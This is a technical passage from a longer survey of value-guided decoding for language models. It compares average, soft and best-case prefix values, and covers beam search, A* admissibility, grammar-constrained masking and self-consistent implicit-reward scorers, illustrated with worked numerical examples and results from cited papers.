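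They add that steering by average value can also end up further from the base model. In the limit, they put the average-value decoder's KL divergence from the base model at log(1/p_L) and the soft-value decoder's at log(1/p_R), where p_L and p_R are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. The second expression omits the divergence from picking the good ending inside the right branch, which adds log 20, or about 3. With that included, the average-value decoder ends up further away only if the base model goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right. In the A/B example it stays closer, with a KL divergence of 0.50 against 1.37, but it scores lower on the combined objective at β = 0.2 (0.45 against 0.59) because it gives up too much reward.

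With pass-or-fail outcomes, the average and soft values rank siblings in the same order. If p is the success probability, then E[exp(r/β)] = 1 + p · (e^(1/β) − 1), which rises with p. But controlled decoding, which uses the average, can still prefer the better sibling much too strongly or too weakly. With β = 0.1, the setting Zhou and colleagues use for mathematics problems, suppose two siblings succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. Weighting by the soft value favors the first by a factor of 2, while controlled decoding favors it by a factor of 12. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the factors are 9.6 and 1.1. Controlled decoding therefore steers strongly where success is already likely and barely at all where it is rare, which is where steering could help most.

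There are still good reasons to use the average value. It is the simplest of the three to learn, since a developer can train a network to predict the final score from each prefix. The average value of a sum of two rewards is also the sum of their average values, however the rewards are related, so a developer can combine separately trained scorers. Soft values don't generally have this property. Steering with exact average values also carries a modest guarantee that responses will score at least as well on average as unsteered ones. This is because the average value of a prefix is the mean of its extensions' values, so shifting probability toward the higher-valued extensions can't lower the expected score.

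### Why a wider beam doesn't help

It might seem that a decoder could make up for a slightly wrong score by keeping more drafts. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which beam search has exact average values and still fails unless the beam is enormous. The base model writes H binary digits at random, and the score depends on the first digit and on the second half of the string:

- If the first digit is 0 and the second half is all zeros, the score is 1.
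- If the first digit is 1, the score is 2^(1−H/2), whatever follows.
- Every other string scores 0.

When H = 40, a string that starts with 0 has a one-in-2²⁰ chance of ending in twenty zeros, so its average value is 2⁻²⁰ throughout the first half. A string that starts with 1 has twice that average value, 2⁻¹⁹. Every prefix that starts with 1 therefore ranks above every prefix that starts with 0, and the number of such prefixes doubles with each digit. They fill a beam of 1,000 by the eleventh digit. Even a beam of half a million drops every string that starts with 0 before the second half begins. The search then returns a score of about 0.000002, although a score of 1 was available.

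Using the same average values as sampling weights works much better. The weights for 0 and 1 as the first digit are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the sampler picks 0 one time in three. In the second half, the average value drops to zero as soon as a 1 appears, so the sampler writes only zeros and gets the full score. A third of its responses are perfect, so keeping the best of a few tries is enough to find one. The beam search fails because it discards the 0 branch entirely, even though the other branch's average value is only twice as high.

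Soft values help only if β is very small. In a second version of the example, strings that start with 1 always score 0.5, and β is 1/((H − 2) · log 2), or about 0.04 for H = 40. Unless its width exceeds 2¹⁹, beam search again drops every string that starts with 0 and returns a string that scores 0.5. Samples from the target distribution have an average score of about 0.67.

The bound on the soft value shows how small β has to be. A prefix's soft value can't exceed the highest soft value among its extensions, so it never falls during greedy decoding. The finished response therefore scores at least V_β(prompt), which is at least V_max − β · log(1/p*), where p* is now the base model's probability of writing a best response from scratch. In the second example p* is 2⁻²¹, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.55, and the actual loss is 0.5. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, β would have to be under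 0.007. Since p* usually shrinks exponentially with length, β has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/H.

### Who finishes the response

Each value rests on an assumption about who writes the rest of the text. The average value assumes the base model, and the best-case value assumes a perfect search. For the soft value, the identity J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*) gives the answer when one applies it to the part of the response after the prefix:

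V_β(prefix) = the highest value of (average r − β · KL divergence from the base model), over all ways of finishing the response.

So the soft value assumes that the decoder will keep steering optimally, and it subtracts a penalty for departing from the base model. After A, optimal steering averages 0.97 and has a KL divergence of 1.45. Subtracting 0.2 · 1.45 gives 0.68, as before. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that this is useful because the formula for V_β needs only completions from the base model, so a developer can find a prefix's value under optimal steering without running the optimal decoder.

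This doesn't carry over to every decoder. Suppose blockwise selection draws K candidates for the opening and then K for the ending, and keeps the one with the highest outcome score. After A, it gets the good ending with probability 1 − 0.8^K. That is 0.36 for K = 2, which makes B the better opening, and 0.49 for K = 3, which makes A better. The exact value for blockwise selection is the expected score when blockwise selection continues the text, so unlike the three standard values, it changes with K.

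In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) try to estimate the value under better continuations directly. They use a model already trained toward the reward r to finish the response after each candidate token, and take the score of the finished text as the token's value. If the trained model matches the target distribution at β = 0.2, the estimates for A and B are 0.97 and 0.4, so A now ranks first.

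The decoder then applies these estimates to the trained model's own probabilities, with a separate strength setting α. With α = 1, the share of A rises from 80 to 88 per cent. This overshoots the target distribution, but Chakraborty and colleagues measure success against the highest reward available. They prove that the shortfall from that reward is at most β times the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the original model, minus a term that depends on α. If there is a single best response, the first term is again β · log(1/p*). In the example, the bound is 0.46 and the actual shortfall is 0.08. This method takes more computation, because the decoder has to complete a response for each of ten candidates before it writes a single token.

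A developer with a model already trained toward r could also sample from it directly. The method is more interesting when the available model was trained toward some other reward, r_old. If both targets are reweightings of the same original model with the same β, the new target is proportional to the old one times exp((r − r_old)/β). Chakraborty and colleagues therefore sample completions from the old model and weight them by that factor. At β = 0.2, a completion that scores 0.5 higher on the new reward than on the old one counts 12 times as much as one that scores the same on both. If the old model rarely writes completions that score well on the new reward, a few samples will dominate the estimate.

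*Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the base model without training it first. The method samples several responses per prompt, labels every prefix with the final score of its response and trains a value network on these labels. It then uses the network to steer decoding, collects new responses from the steered decoder, retrains the network and repeats. In the A/B example, the first round gives A a value of 0.2 and B a value of 0.4, so the decoder prefers B. In the second round, the steered decoder completes the responses, which raises A's value to 0.97 and ranks it above B.

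This corrects the ranking but not the weights. Liu and colleagues define the optimal value as the average reward under the optimal policy, without a KL penalty, and put it into the same exponential formula. With the original base model and λ = 5, that gives A a share of 95 per cent instead of 80. Their algorithm also replaces the base model with the steered decoder for the next round, so the steering accumulates and can move the text further from the original model each time.

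Zhou and colleagues also train in rounds, but unlike the other methods, theirs uses different decoders to write the prefix and to finish it. The current steered decoder writes up to a random point, and the base model writes the rest. The network therefore trains on the kind of prefix it will see in use, while its target stays the same from round to round. It learns the whole distribution of final scores rather than one average, so the operator can change β later without retraining. However, the soft value depends mostly on rare good endings, which a small sample can miss. With eight completions of A, there is a 17 per cent chance that none ends well, and the estimated soft value is then 0 instead of 0.68.

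## Admissibility: never ruling out the best completion

Every real prefix scorer makes errors. Admissibility allows errors in one direction only. An admissible scorer may rate a prefix too high, but it never rates one below the best completion that the prefix still allows:

U(prefix) ≥ V_max(prefix),

where U is the prefix score. The idea comes from route planning, where rough estimates are enough to find the shortest route as long as they err in the right direction.

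### A* search

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, looked for the cheapest path through a network, such as cities joined by roads. Their algorithm, A* ("A star"), keeps a list of open places, which it has reached but not yet explored. Each place n on the list has a priority

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost that remains. The algorithm repeats three steps:

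1. Take the open place with the lowest f.
2. If it is a destination, stop and return the route to it.
3. Otherwise, expand it: take it off the list and add the places one step further on.

A* always finds a shortest route if its estimate h never exceeds the true remaining distance. The straight-line distance to the destination meets this condition because no road can be shorter. Hart and colleagues called an algorithm with this guarantee admissible, and later writers also use the word for the estimate.

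For text, the places are prefixes, each step adds a token, and the destinations are finished responses. The decoder wants the highest score rather than the lowest cost, so the inequality flips. Because the reward arrives only at the end, g is zero for every unfinished prefix and the priority is simply U. (The path so far does matter if tokens have costs of their own. The single most probable response under the target distribution maximises log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, and in that search g is the negative log-probability of the tokens already written.)

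The first finished response the search takes off the list is optimal. To prove this, let y* be a best response. Until the search finishes, some prefix of y* is always on the list, because the search starts from the prompt and adds the next longer prefix of y* each time it expands one. By admissibility, that prefix has a rating of at least r(y*). The search always takes the highest-rated entry, so when it takes a finished response ŷ, r(ŷ) is at least the prefix's rating and therefore at least r(y*). A length limit ensures that the search ends.

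In the A/B example, A ends at 1 or 0 and B always ends at 0.4. Suppose a scorer rates A at 1.1 and B at 1.3, both too high and in the wrong order. A* expands B first and puts its ending on the list at 0.4. A now has the highest rating, so the search expands it and adds endings worth 1 and 0. The ending worth 1 is now at the top of the list, so the search returns it. The search made one unnecessary expansion because the scorer overrated B.

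Average values are generally not admissible, because an average is below the maximum unless all completions score the same. With average values of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the search expands B, finds B's ending at the top of the list, and stops without expanding A. The proof also shows that if a scorer underrates the prefixes of the best response by at most ε, the search returns a response that scores at most ε below the best. For soft values, ε is at most β · log(1/p*), so the guarantee is no better than the one for greedy decoding.

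Hart and colleagues also assume a version of the triangle inequality, which requires h(m) to be no greater than the cost of going from m to n plus h(n). When all the reward comes at the end, this means that the score must never rise as the text gets longer. That is reasonable, since each added token can only remove possible endings. On a road map, the condition keeps the search from having to reopen places it has already explored. A search over text never has to do this anyway, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. A scorer that breaks the rule is easy to repair by assigning each prefix the lowest score given so far along its path, including its own. The repaired score is still admissible and may be more accurate. Search theorists call this condition "consistency", but it is an inequality about best endings and has little to do with self-consistency, which is an equation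 about averages.

### A decoder that cannot go back

The guarantee depends on keeping the list, so that the search can return to earlier options. A greedy decoder that rates A at 1.1 and B at 1.3 writes B and has discarded A by the time it reaches the ending worth 0.4. Capping the ratings at 1, the highest possible outcome score, would produce a tie, which the decoder would break correctly half the time.

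At every prefix a one-pass decoder reaches, the top-rated next token must be one that can still lead to the best available completion. Only the order of the ratings matters. For example, if token A can lead to the best completion and token B can't, greedy decoding correctly picks A when A is rated 0.3 and B is rated 0.1, even if both ratings are far too low.

Beam search finds the best response only if a prefix of that response stays among the W highest-rated prefixes at every step. It competes with prefixes from other branches, so ordering siblings correctly is not enough. If the decoder draws its candidates from the base model, they must also include the one that continues the best response.

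### Almost perfect estimates can still be slow

Before A* returns a response, it must expand every reachable prefix rated above that response's score, since any of them might lead to something better. Rating every prefix at the maximum is admissible, but the search must then expand almost every prefix unless it happens to find a response with the maximum score.

Weighted A*, which _Faster Than Weighted A*_ (2008) credits to Pohl (1970), gives up some quality for speed. It uses the priority g + w · h with w ≥ 1, and the route it returns costs at most w times the lowest possible cost. This bound holds because every place on a lowest-cost route has a priority of at most w · (g + true remaining cost), which is w times that route's total cost. Dinh, Russell and Su (2007) prove the same bound in *On the Value of Good Advice* for any estimate that is too high by at most a factor of w along a lowest-cost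 route.

For text, one can define the cost of a response as 1 − r. Since g is then zero until the response is complete, the weight doesn't change the order of unfinished prefixes and only lets the search stop earlier. With w = 2, it can return a response that scores 0.9 once no open prefix is rated above 0.95. The guarantee is strong only if an excellent response exists. If the best response scores 0.6, the search may return one that scores 0.2.

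Such compromises are often necessary even when the estimate is nearly exact, as *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) shows for standard planning puzzles. The paper uses an estimate that equals the true number of remaining moves minus a small constant. In one puzzle, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With an estimate one move too low, A* has to expand at least 34,301 states for 10 balls and about 122 million for 20. With an estimate three moves too low, it has to expand nearly every state. The order in which the robot carries the balls hardly matters, so almost every arrangement of the balls lies on some plan that is optimal or very close to it, and the search cannot rule any of them out.

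Text has the same difficulty because there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose a response has twenty places where either of two words would do, and all the resulting versions score 0.90. With exact ratings, and ties going to the longer prefix, A* finds one of them after 20 expansions. If the scorer instead rates every unfinished version at 0.91, the search expands all 1,048,575 of them before it accepts a finished one. A search that tolerates a loss of 0.01 again needs only 20 expansions.

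Helmert and Röger mention an older and more hopeful result, also by Pohl, in which a constant error costs only a linear number of expansions. It assumes that no two routes lead to the same state, which is true of text, and that there is only one goal, which is not. Dinh and colleagues analyse trees with many goals, where the cost of a goal is its depth and the estimate is always within a fraction ε of the true remaining distance. If the nearest goal is k steps away and each node has d branches, A* expands at most

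2d^(εk) + k · N_ε

nodes when the estimate is admissible, where N_ε is the number of goals at depths below (1 + ε)k. Without admissibility, the bound has 2ε in place of ε. For d = 10, k = 40 and ε = 0.05, the first term is 200 with an admissible estimate and 20,000 without. Admissibility can therefore save a lot of work as well as guarantee the best result. However, the second term counts near-optimal solutions, and in text that number can be enormous.

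### Almost any opening can be rescued

A more basic problem in open-ended writing is that nearly every opening can still lead to a highly rated completion, since a writer can quote, retract or correct whatever came before. The tenant's message to the landlord could begin "Dear Mr Hall, you crook" and continue "– that is how my brother wanted me to start. I would rather ask you politely to return the £600 by Friday." If the outcome evaluator gives this message 0.9, an admissible scorer must give the insulting prefix at least 0.9. Best-case values are therefore close to the maximum for nearly every prefix, and an admissible score barely distinguishes between them.

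The base model would almost never write that reversal, so a rating of 0.1 for "crook", though inadmissible, is much more useful because it reflects what is likely to follow.

A developer can't establish by sampling that a learned scorer is admissible. Sampling can show that a prefix was rated too low, by finding a completion better than the rating, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. A network trained on the best of several rollouts will tend to rate prefixes too low, which is the error admissibility forbids.

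Chatziveroglou (2025) gives up strict admissibility in _A*-Decoding_ for similar reasons. He argues that "optimality" is ambiguous for generated language and that a more informative estimate finds good solutions within a practical budget. The method searches over steps of a mathematical solution. A process reward model gives each prefix a score R between 0 and 1, and the estimate is h = 1 − R. The cost of a step is the improvement in the score, or zero if the score falls.

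It seems odd to charge for improvement. Chatziveroglou compares it to distance covered on a map. Adding up the terms shows what the search actually prefers:

f(prefix) = h(prompt) + the sum of all falls in R along the way.

A rise in the score R lowers h and raises g by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. A solution whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore has the same priority as one that stays at 0.5, and if the first then falls to 0.85, it ranks behind the second. The search thus favors solutions whose score never drops much over solutions with a high score. This may work because a sharp drop often indicates a mistake.

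This cost satisfies the triangle inequality, since the cost of a step is never less than the fall in h. The estimate would therefore be admissible if it were zero at every finished solution. But a finished solution has an estimate of 1 − R, which is rarely zero, so admissibility doesn't follow. Even if it did, the guarantee would concern drops in the process reward model's score, not the correctness of the answer. The search also accepts only the first five prefixes to arrive at each depth and discards the rest whatever their scores, which would break an optimality guarantee.

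The results are nonetheless good, especially for weak models. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the average number of tokens generated per problem in brackets.

| Model | One attempt | Best-of-64 | A*-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.6% | 51.4% (30,783) | 64.4% (35,365) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 72.6% (35,150) | 76.4% (37,567) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2% | 85.2% (38,558) | 83.0% (28,307) |
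| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 89.4% (33,344) | 88.2% (23,037) |

With the Llama models, searching over unfinished solutions clearly beats ranking finished ones. With the stronger Qwen models, best-of-64 is slightly more accurate, but the search uses 27 to 31 per cent fewer tokens. The pattern is similar on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition. With the smallest Llama model, the search solves four problems and best-of-64 solves one, while with the larger Qwen model, the search solves nine and best-of-64 solves eleven. Accuracy also depends heavily on the scorer. When Chatziveroglou replaced the 7-billion-parameter process reward model with one of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on 100 MATH500 problems fell at every token budget, and drawing more candidates didn't help.

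### Where a prefix can be beyond rescue

Admissible scores become informative when a mistake is permanent. If a response must not contain a password, a prefix that contains it has a best-case value of zero, whatever follows. The same holds for a program that has already broken the grammar of its language. It can also hold for text that a user reads as it streams, if the evaluator judges everything the user has seen. If the evaluator instead gives credit for later corrections, the same prefix could still be rescued.

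In these cases, a decoder that blocks only prefixes with an admissible rating below a threshold τ never blocks a response that would have scored τ or more, because every prefix of that response has a rating of at least τ. A guard that cuts off text that would have ended harmlessly violates admissibility.

An admissible filter may still let through prefixes that have no valid ending. The five-letter rule that allowed "mortg" was admissible because it blocked only text that had already broken the rule. A stricter filter, like the one in *AdapTrack* (2025), also checks whether any valid ending remains, so it equals the best-case value.

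Good bounds also exist when a program can represent all the possible texts compactly. A speech recogniser, for example, produces a lattice, a finite network whose paths are candidate transcriptions. The most probable wording is hard to find because several paths can spell the same words, and their probabilities add up. Gorman and Allauzen (2022), in _A* shortest string decoding for non-idempotent semirings_, run A* with the total probability of all remaining paths as the estimate. This estimate is admissible because the total can't be smaller than the probability of any one ending, and a single backward pass through the lattice computes it. On 700 lattices from Google Voice Search, the search built only a small fraction of a network that can be exponentially larger than the original lattice. The same bound doesn't help with an ordinary language model, because the probabilities of all completions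 of a prefix always sum to 1.

### A correct mask can still distort sampling

A* can overrate a prefix and still find the best completion because it keeps a list of other prefixes it can return to. A left-to-right sampler keeps no such list, so even an exact mask distorts its output.

Suppose the base model opens with A 90 per cent of the time and with B 10 per cent. It reaches a valid ending in 1 per cent of cases from A and 90 per cent from B. Both openings can lead to a valid ending, so a mask that removes only impossible prefixes keeps both, and the decoder still writes A 90 per cent of the time. But only 0.009/(0.009 + 0.09), or about 9 per cent, of the base model's valid responses begin with A. The odds of A under the mask are therefore 90 times higher than among those valid responses, which is the ratio of the two success probabilities.

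According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the cause is that decoding keeps a prefix even when its most probable continuations are errors. The mask removes those continuations, and all their probability goes to the remaining ones, however unlikely they were to begin with.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on a real model with the grammar described earlier, which accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string that begins with 1. Mixtral-8x7B was asked for a binary string that ends with a 1. Without the grammar, it followed the instruction about 90 per cent of the time. With masking, every output was valid under the grammar, but only 30 per cent followed the instruction. About half the time, the masked model began with 0 and then had to write 00000, which had a tiny probability under the unmasked model.

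Park and colleagues call the success probability "expected future grammaticality". Their fix, ASAp, starts with the mask's values of 0 and 1 as estimates of this probability and lowers them using its own samples. After each sample, it works backwards from the end, setting the estimate for each prefix of the sample to the average of the estimates for its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities, with zero for every token the grammar forbids.

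In the A/B example, suppose the grammar forbids 99 per cent of the probability immediately after A, and 10 per cent immediately after B. Once the decoder samples a response that begins with A, it lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01, and the share of A falls from 90 to 8 per cent. After it samples a response that begins with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 and the share of A rises to the correct 9 per cent. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true success probabilities and converge to them as the number of samples grows.

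Convergence can be very slow, because the decoder finds forbidden continuations only along paths it has sampled. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 tasks. On one program-writing problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times, against 12 for masking. On another, it produced a correct program 69 times, against 363 for masking, which happened to favor the most likely answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp may need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

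A developer who uses the same grammar for many requests can learn the success probabilities in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* does this by drawing 1,000 unconstrained completions for each grammar and labelling every prefix by whether the finished text was valid. A small logistic regression then predicts that label from the candidate token and the position in the grammar, which the masking software already tracks. The decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by the prediction. The mask stays in place, so a bad prediction can distort the output but not make it invalid.

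The table gives averages over 14 grammars for expressions that manipulate strings of bits. ASAp had 100 samples per grammar, far too few for it to converge.

| Method | KL divergence from the correct distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| Masking with learned success probabilities | 0.038 | 2.52 |

The learned correction was faster than plain masking, probably because it avoids openings that force the model into long, unnatural completions. It was less reliable on database queries. On the only one of the four queries that combined several tables, its divergence was 0.375, against 0.251 for masking. The regression uses only a summary of the prefix, so it gives the same estimate to any two prefixes with the same summary, even if the base model would continue them quite differently.

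## Consistency between a prefix's score and the scores of its continuations

Park and colleagues' correction for masked decoding resets a prefix's score to the average of its extensions' scores. With a self-consistent scorer, every prefix already has that average:

S(prefix) = the sum, over all next tokens, of π_ref(token | prefix) · S(prefix + token).

Search theorists also use "consistency" for the triangle inequality, and Xie and colleagues use "score consistency" for a condition that compares prefixes of different responses. Neither condition implies the equation above or follows from it.

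### A fair game

The prefix score can be read as a forecast of how the response will end. Some tokens raise it and others lower it, but if the scorer is self-consistent and the base model is writing, the average change is zero. Mathematicians call such a sequence of scores a martingale. Mudgal and colleagues make the same point when they note that the base model's advantage, its average gain in value from the next token, is always zero.

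Applying the equation repeatedly shows that a prefix's score equals the average score of its finished continuations. The scores of finished responses therefore determine all the earlier scores, and a self-consistent scorer is the exact value function of the outcome score it assigns to finished text. That outcome score may differ from r.

The average value satisfies the equation. The soft value V_β doesn't, but exp(V_β/β) does. The best-case value satisfies the equation if a maximum replaces the average. From here on, S stands for the multiplier on each token's probability, because that is what matters for a decoder that samples.

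Suppose the tenant's message has only two parts. The base model opens with either a request for the deposit or thanks, with equal probability, then adds either a deadline or a vague closing, again with equal probability. The goal is to produce each finished message with a frequency proportional to its score from the evaluator. The percentages show how often a steered decoder produces each one.

| Text | Correct score | Self-consistent scorer | Inconsistent scorer |
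|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thanks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Request, deadline | 0.9 (45%) | 0.5 (25%) | 0.9 (30%) |
| Request, vague closing | 0.3 (15%) | 0.3 (15%) | 0.3 (10%) |
| Thanks, deadline | 0.5 (25%) | 0.9 (45%) | 0.5 (37.5%) |
| Thanks, vague closing | 0.3 (15%) | 0.3 (15%) | 0.3 (22.5%) |

The inconsistent scorer scores every finished message correctly. But its score predictably rises after a request, from 0.4 to an average of 0.6, and falls after thanks. The decoder therefore opens with thanks too often, and the frequencies of finished messages don't match their scores.

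With the self-consistent scorer, the frequencies match its final scores exactly, but those scores are wrong because they favor a message that opens with thanks. The evaluator's average is 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 for the inconsistent scorer and well below the 0.62 for correct scores. Self-consistency makes the steps agree with the scorer's final scores, but it can't correct errors in those scores.

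### Why the error need not grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues work out what self-consistency is worth to a decoder that reweights token by token. Suppose every prefix score is within a factor κ of the correct one, above or below. They measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses, which is at most 1. Their bounds on the distance between the decoder's output and the target distribution are

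- H · √(2 log κ) for scorers in general, and
- √(2 log κ) for self-consistent scorers.

Both bounds gain a small extra term if there are too many possible next tokens to score them all. With errors of up to 1 per cent, the second bound is 0.14 at any length. The first exceeds 1 from the eighth token on, so it is uninformative for longer responses.

The proof is short. Because the scorer is the exact value function of its own final scores, the decoder samples exactly from

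π̃(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · S(y).

The only remaining error is the gap between π̃ and the target. On any finished response, S is off by a factor of at most κ, and so is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the two distributions' probabilities for that response differ by a factor of at most κ². The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio, so it is at most 2 log κ. The bound on total variation then follows from a standard inequality.

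By the same steps, the loss on the combined objective J is at most 2β log κ, compared with 2Hβ log κ for scorers in general. For β = 0.2, errors of 1 per cent (κ = 1.01) and a length of 1,000 tokens (H = 1,000), these limits are about 0.004 and 4, with outcome scores between 0 and 1.

However, the theorem takes κ as given, and κ may be larger for longer responses. If a scorer multiplies one factor per token, and each factor along some response is 1 per cent too high, the score after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000 times too high. Self-consistency stops the decoder from adding errors of its own, but the scorer must still be trained to score long responses accurately. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that self-consistent scorers may be harder to learn.

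### Scores from the ratio of two models

One way to guarantee self-consistency is to use a second language model, π̃, and define

S(prefix) = π̃(prefix) / π_ref(prefix).

Multiplying S(prefix + token) by π_ref(token | prefix) cancels the base model's probability of the new token and leaves S(prefix) · π̃(token | prefix). Summing over all next tokens then gives S(prefix), because the probabilities π̃ gives them sum to 1. The equation therefore holds for any second model, however badly trained. Papers call such scorers "implicit" because nobody trains a separate network to output a score.

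The second model often comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without first training a reward model. Rearranging the formula for the target distribution gives

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels, and the loss depends only on the two models' probabilities.

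Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what this implies for single tokens. When all the reward comes at the end,

β · log(π*(token | prefix)/π_ref(token | prefix)) = V_β(prefix + token) − V_β(prefix).

In the earlier A/B example with β = 0.2, the soft value before the first token is 0.59. Starting with A raises it to 0.68, and starting with B lowers it to 0.40. The log-ratios give the same changes, because the target distribution raises the probability of A from 50 to 80 per cent and lowers the probability of B to 20 per cent.

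The sum of the log-ratios is therefore the soft value of the prefix minus that of the prompt. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any pair of models and any training loss, provided that "reward" means the reward the pair implies. The paper describes the result as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, which is true of the implied reward but may be false of r.

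Log-ratios can identify specific mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and made the entry-level job a management position. A DPO model's log-ratios changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else. Rafailov and colleagues present this as a qualitative illustration rather than a measurement.

If π_ref is the model being steered, steering with the ratio just reproduces π̃, and a developer could sample from π̃ directly. The method is more useful when π̃ is small and the model to be steered is large. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, used a tuned and an untuned copy of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters each, to steer GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The decoder multiplies each of the large model's token probabilities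 by

(π_tuned(token) / π_untuned(token))^w.

The experiments compared this ratio with an explicit scorer, a network trained to predict the final reward from each prefix. When the decoder reweighted individual tokens, the ratio clearly improved the sentiment of film reviews, while the explicit scorer made little difference. When the decoder ranked whole blocks of text, the explicit scorer helped more. A combined method uses the ratio to sample tokens and the explicit scorer to rank blocks. This method raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.5 to 26.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following.

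Rohatgi and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the ratio's advantage in choosing tokens. It can explain only part of that advantage, because it requires the score to be self-consistent under the model being steered. Suppose the untuned small model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the tuned one gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which average 1 under the small model. If the large model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios average 1.48, so the score rises on average. Rescaling could cancel this rise if it were the same at every prefix of a given length, but it depends on the large model's next-token probabilities. Setting w to anything other than 1 also breaks the equation. The comparison between the ratio and the explicit scorer also includes a second difference, because the ratio estimates a soft value and the scorer estimates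 an average value.

*GenARM* (2024) uses a similar scorer without the denominator. According to *PARM* (2025), the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under a language model trained on preference pairs. Applying the target distribution's formula to that reward one token at a time multiplies each token's base probability by π_r(token)^(1/β), where π_r is the trained model. The score is easy to compute, but it isn't self-consistent. With β = 1 and two tokens to which the reward model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the average multiplier is 0.5 if the base model is evenly split and 0.74 if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. So the decoder doesn't sample from the target distribution for its own reward. *UniARM* (2026) extends this kind of reward model to several objectives at once.

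### Training fixes only the sum

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training constrains only the sum of the log-ratios over the whole response, while the decoder uses them one token or step at a time. Many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit the same labels.

This seems to contradict the point that final scores determine all the earlier ones. But that requires the final scores of every response the base model could write, and training uses only a sample. Suppose a two-token solution can begin with A or B and end with C or D, and the base model considers all four combinations equally likely. The training data contain only AC, marked correct, and BD, marked wrong. Two trained models fit these labels equally well:

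| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening with A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of C after A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of D after B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score of AC (relative to the base model) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Score of BD | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score of A | 1.8 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0.2 | 1 |

Both scorers are exactly self-consistent. The first steers a decoder strongly toward A, while the second doesn't steer it toward either prefix. They give different scores to AD and BC, which nobody sampled. More data would narrow the choice of scorer, but the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

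Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it differently. Their method, IPVRM, divides the summed log-ratio by the number of tokens so far and trains the result to predict, at every prefix, whether the solution will be correct. The table compares it with Yuan and colleagues' earlier method, which is trained only on the final sum. ProcessBench tests how well a method finds errors, and best-of-N tests how well it ranks finished solutions.

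| Underlying model | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 → 39.1 | 25.1 → 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 → 45.6 | 46.7 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 → 34.0 | 8.4 → 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 → 38.3 | 20.3 → 20.7 |

We would expect these results if training determines the sum but leaves the split uncertain. The two methods perform similarly at ranking finished solutions, which needs only the sum, but IPVRM is clearly better at finding mistakes, which depends on the split. A further experiment with the 0.6-billion-parameter model is consistent with this explanation. Giving more weight to early prefixes in training improved ProcessBench scores, while giving more weight to late ones improved best-of-N.

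The evidence for steering is weaker, since neither test requires the scorer to choose between unfinished solutions. The ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training data, which may explain some of the gap. The gap is also much smaller for the largest model, at 3.4 points compared with 13.7 for the smallest.

The older method also has good results. Yuan and colleagues trained a scorer on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled only right or wrong. It was better at choosing among 64 solutions than a scorer trained on rollout labels, even though collecting those labels took about 39 times as much computation as training on outcomes. They scored each solution by its worst step, so the way the score was divided among steps affected the choice. Adding step labels brought no further improvement.

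With Gao and colleagues' repair, the summed log-ratio still gives a self-consistent multiplier, but the length-adjusted score they train generally doesn't. They warn against reading that score as a strictly calibrated probability.

### Training each score toward its successors

A network can also be trained to give self-consistent scores. In CD-Q, one of two training methods that Mudgal and colleagues propose, the target for an unfinished prefix is the average of the network's current scores for the prefix's one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities for those tokens. The target for a finished response is its reward. The loss is the squared difference between score and target, and each update treats the target as fixed.

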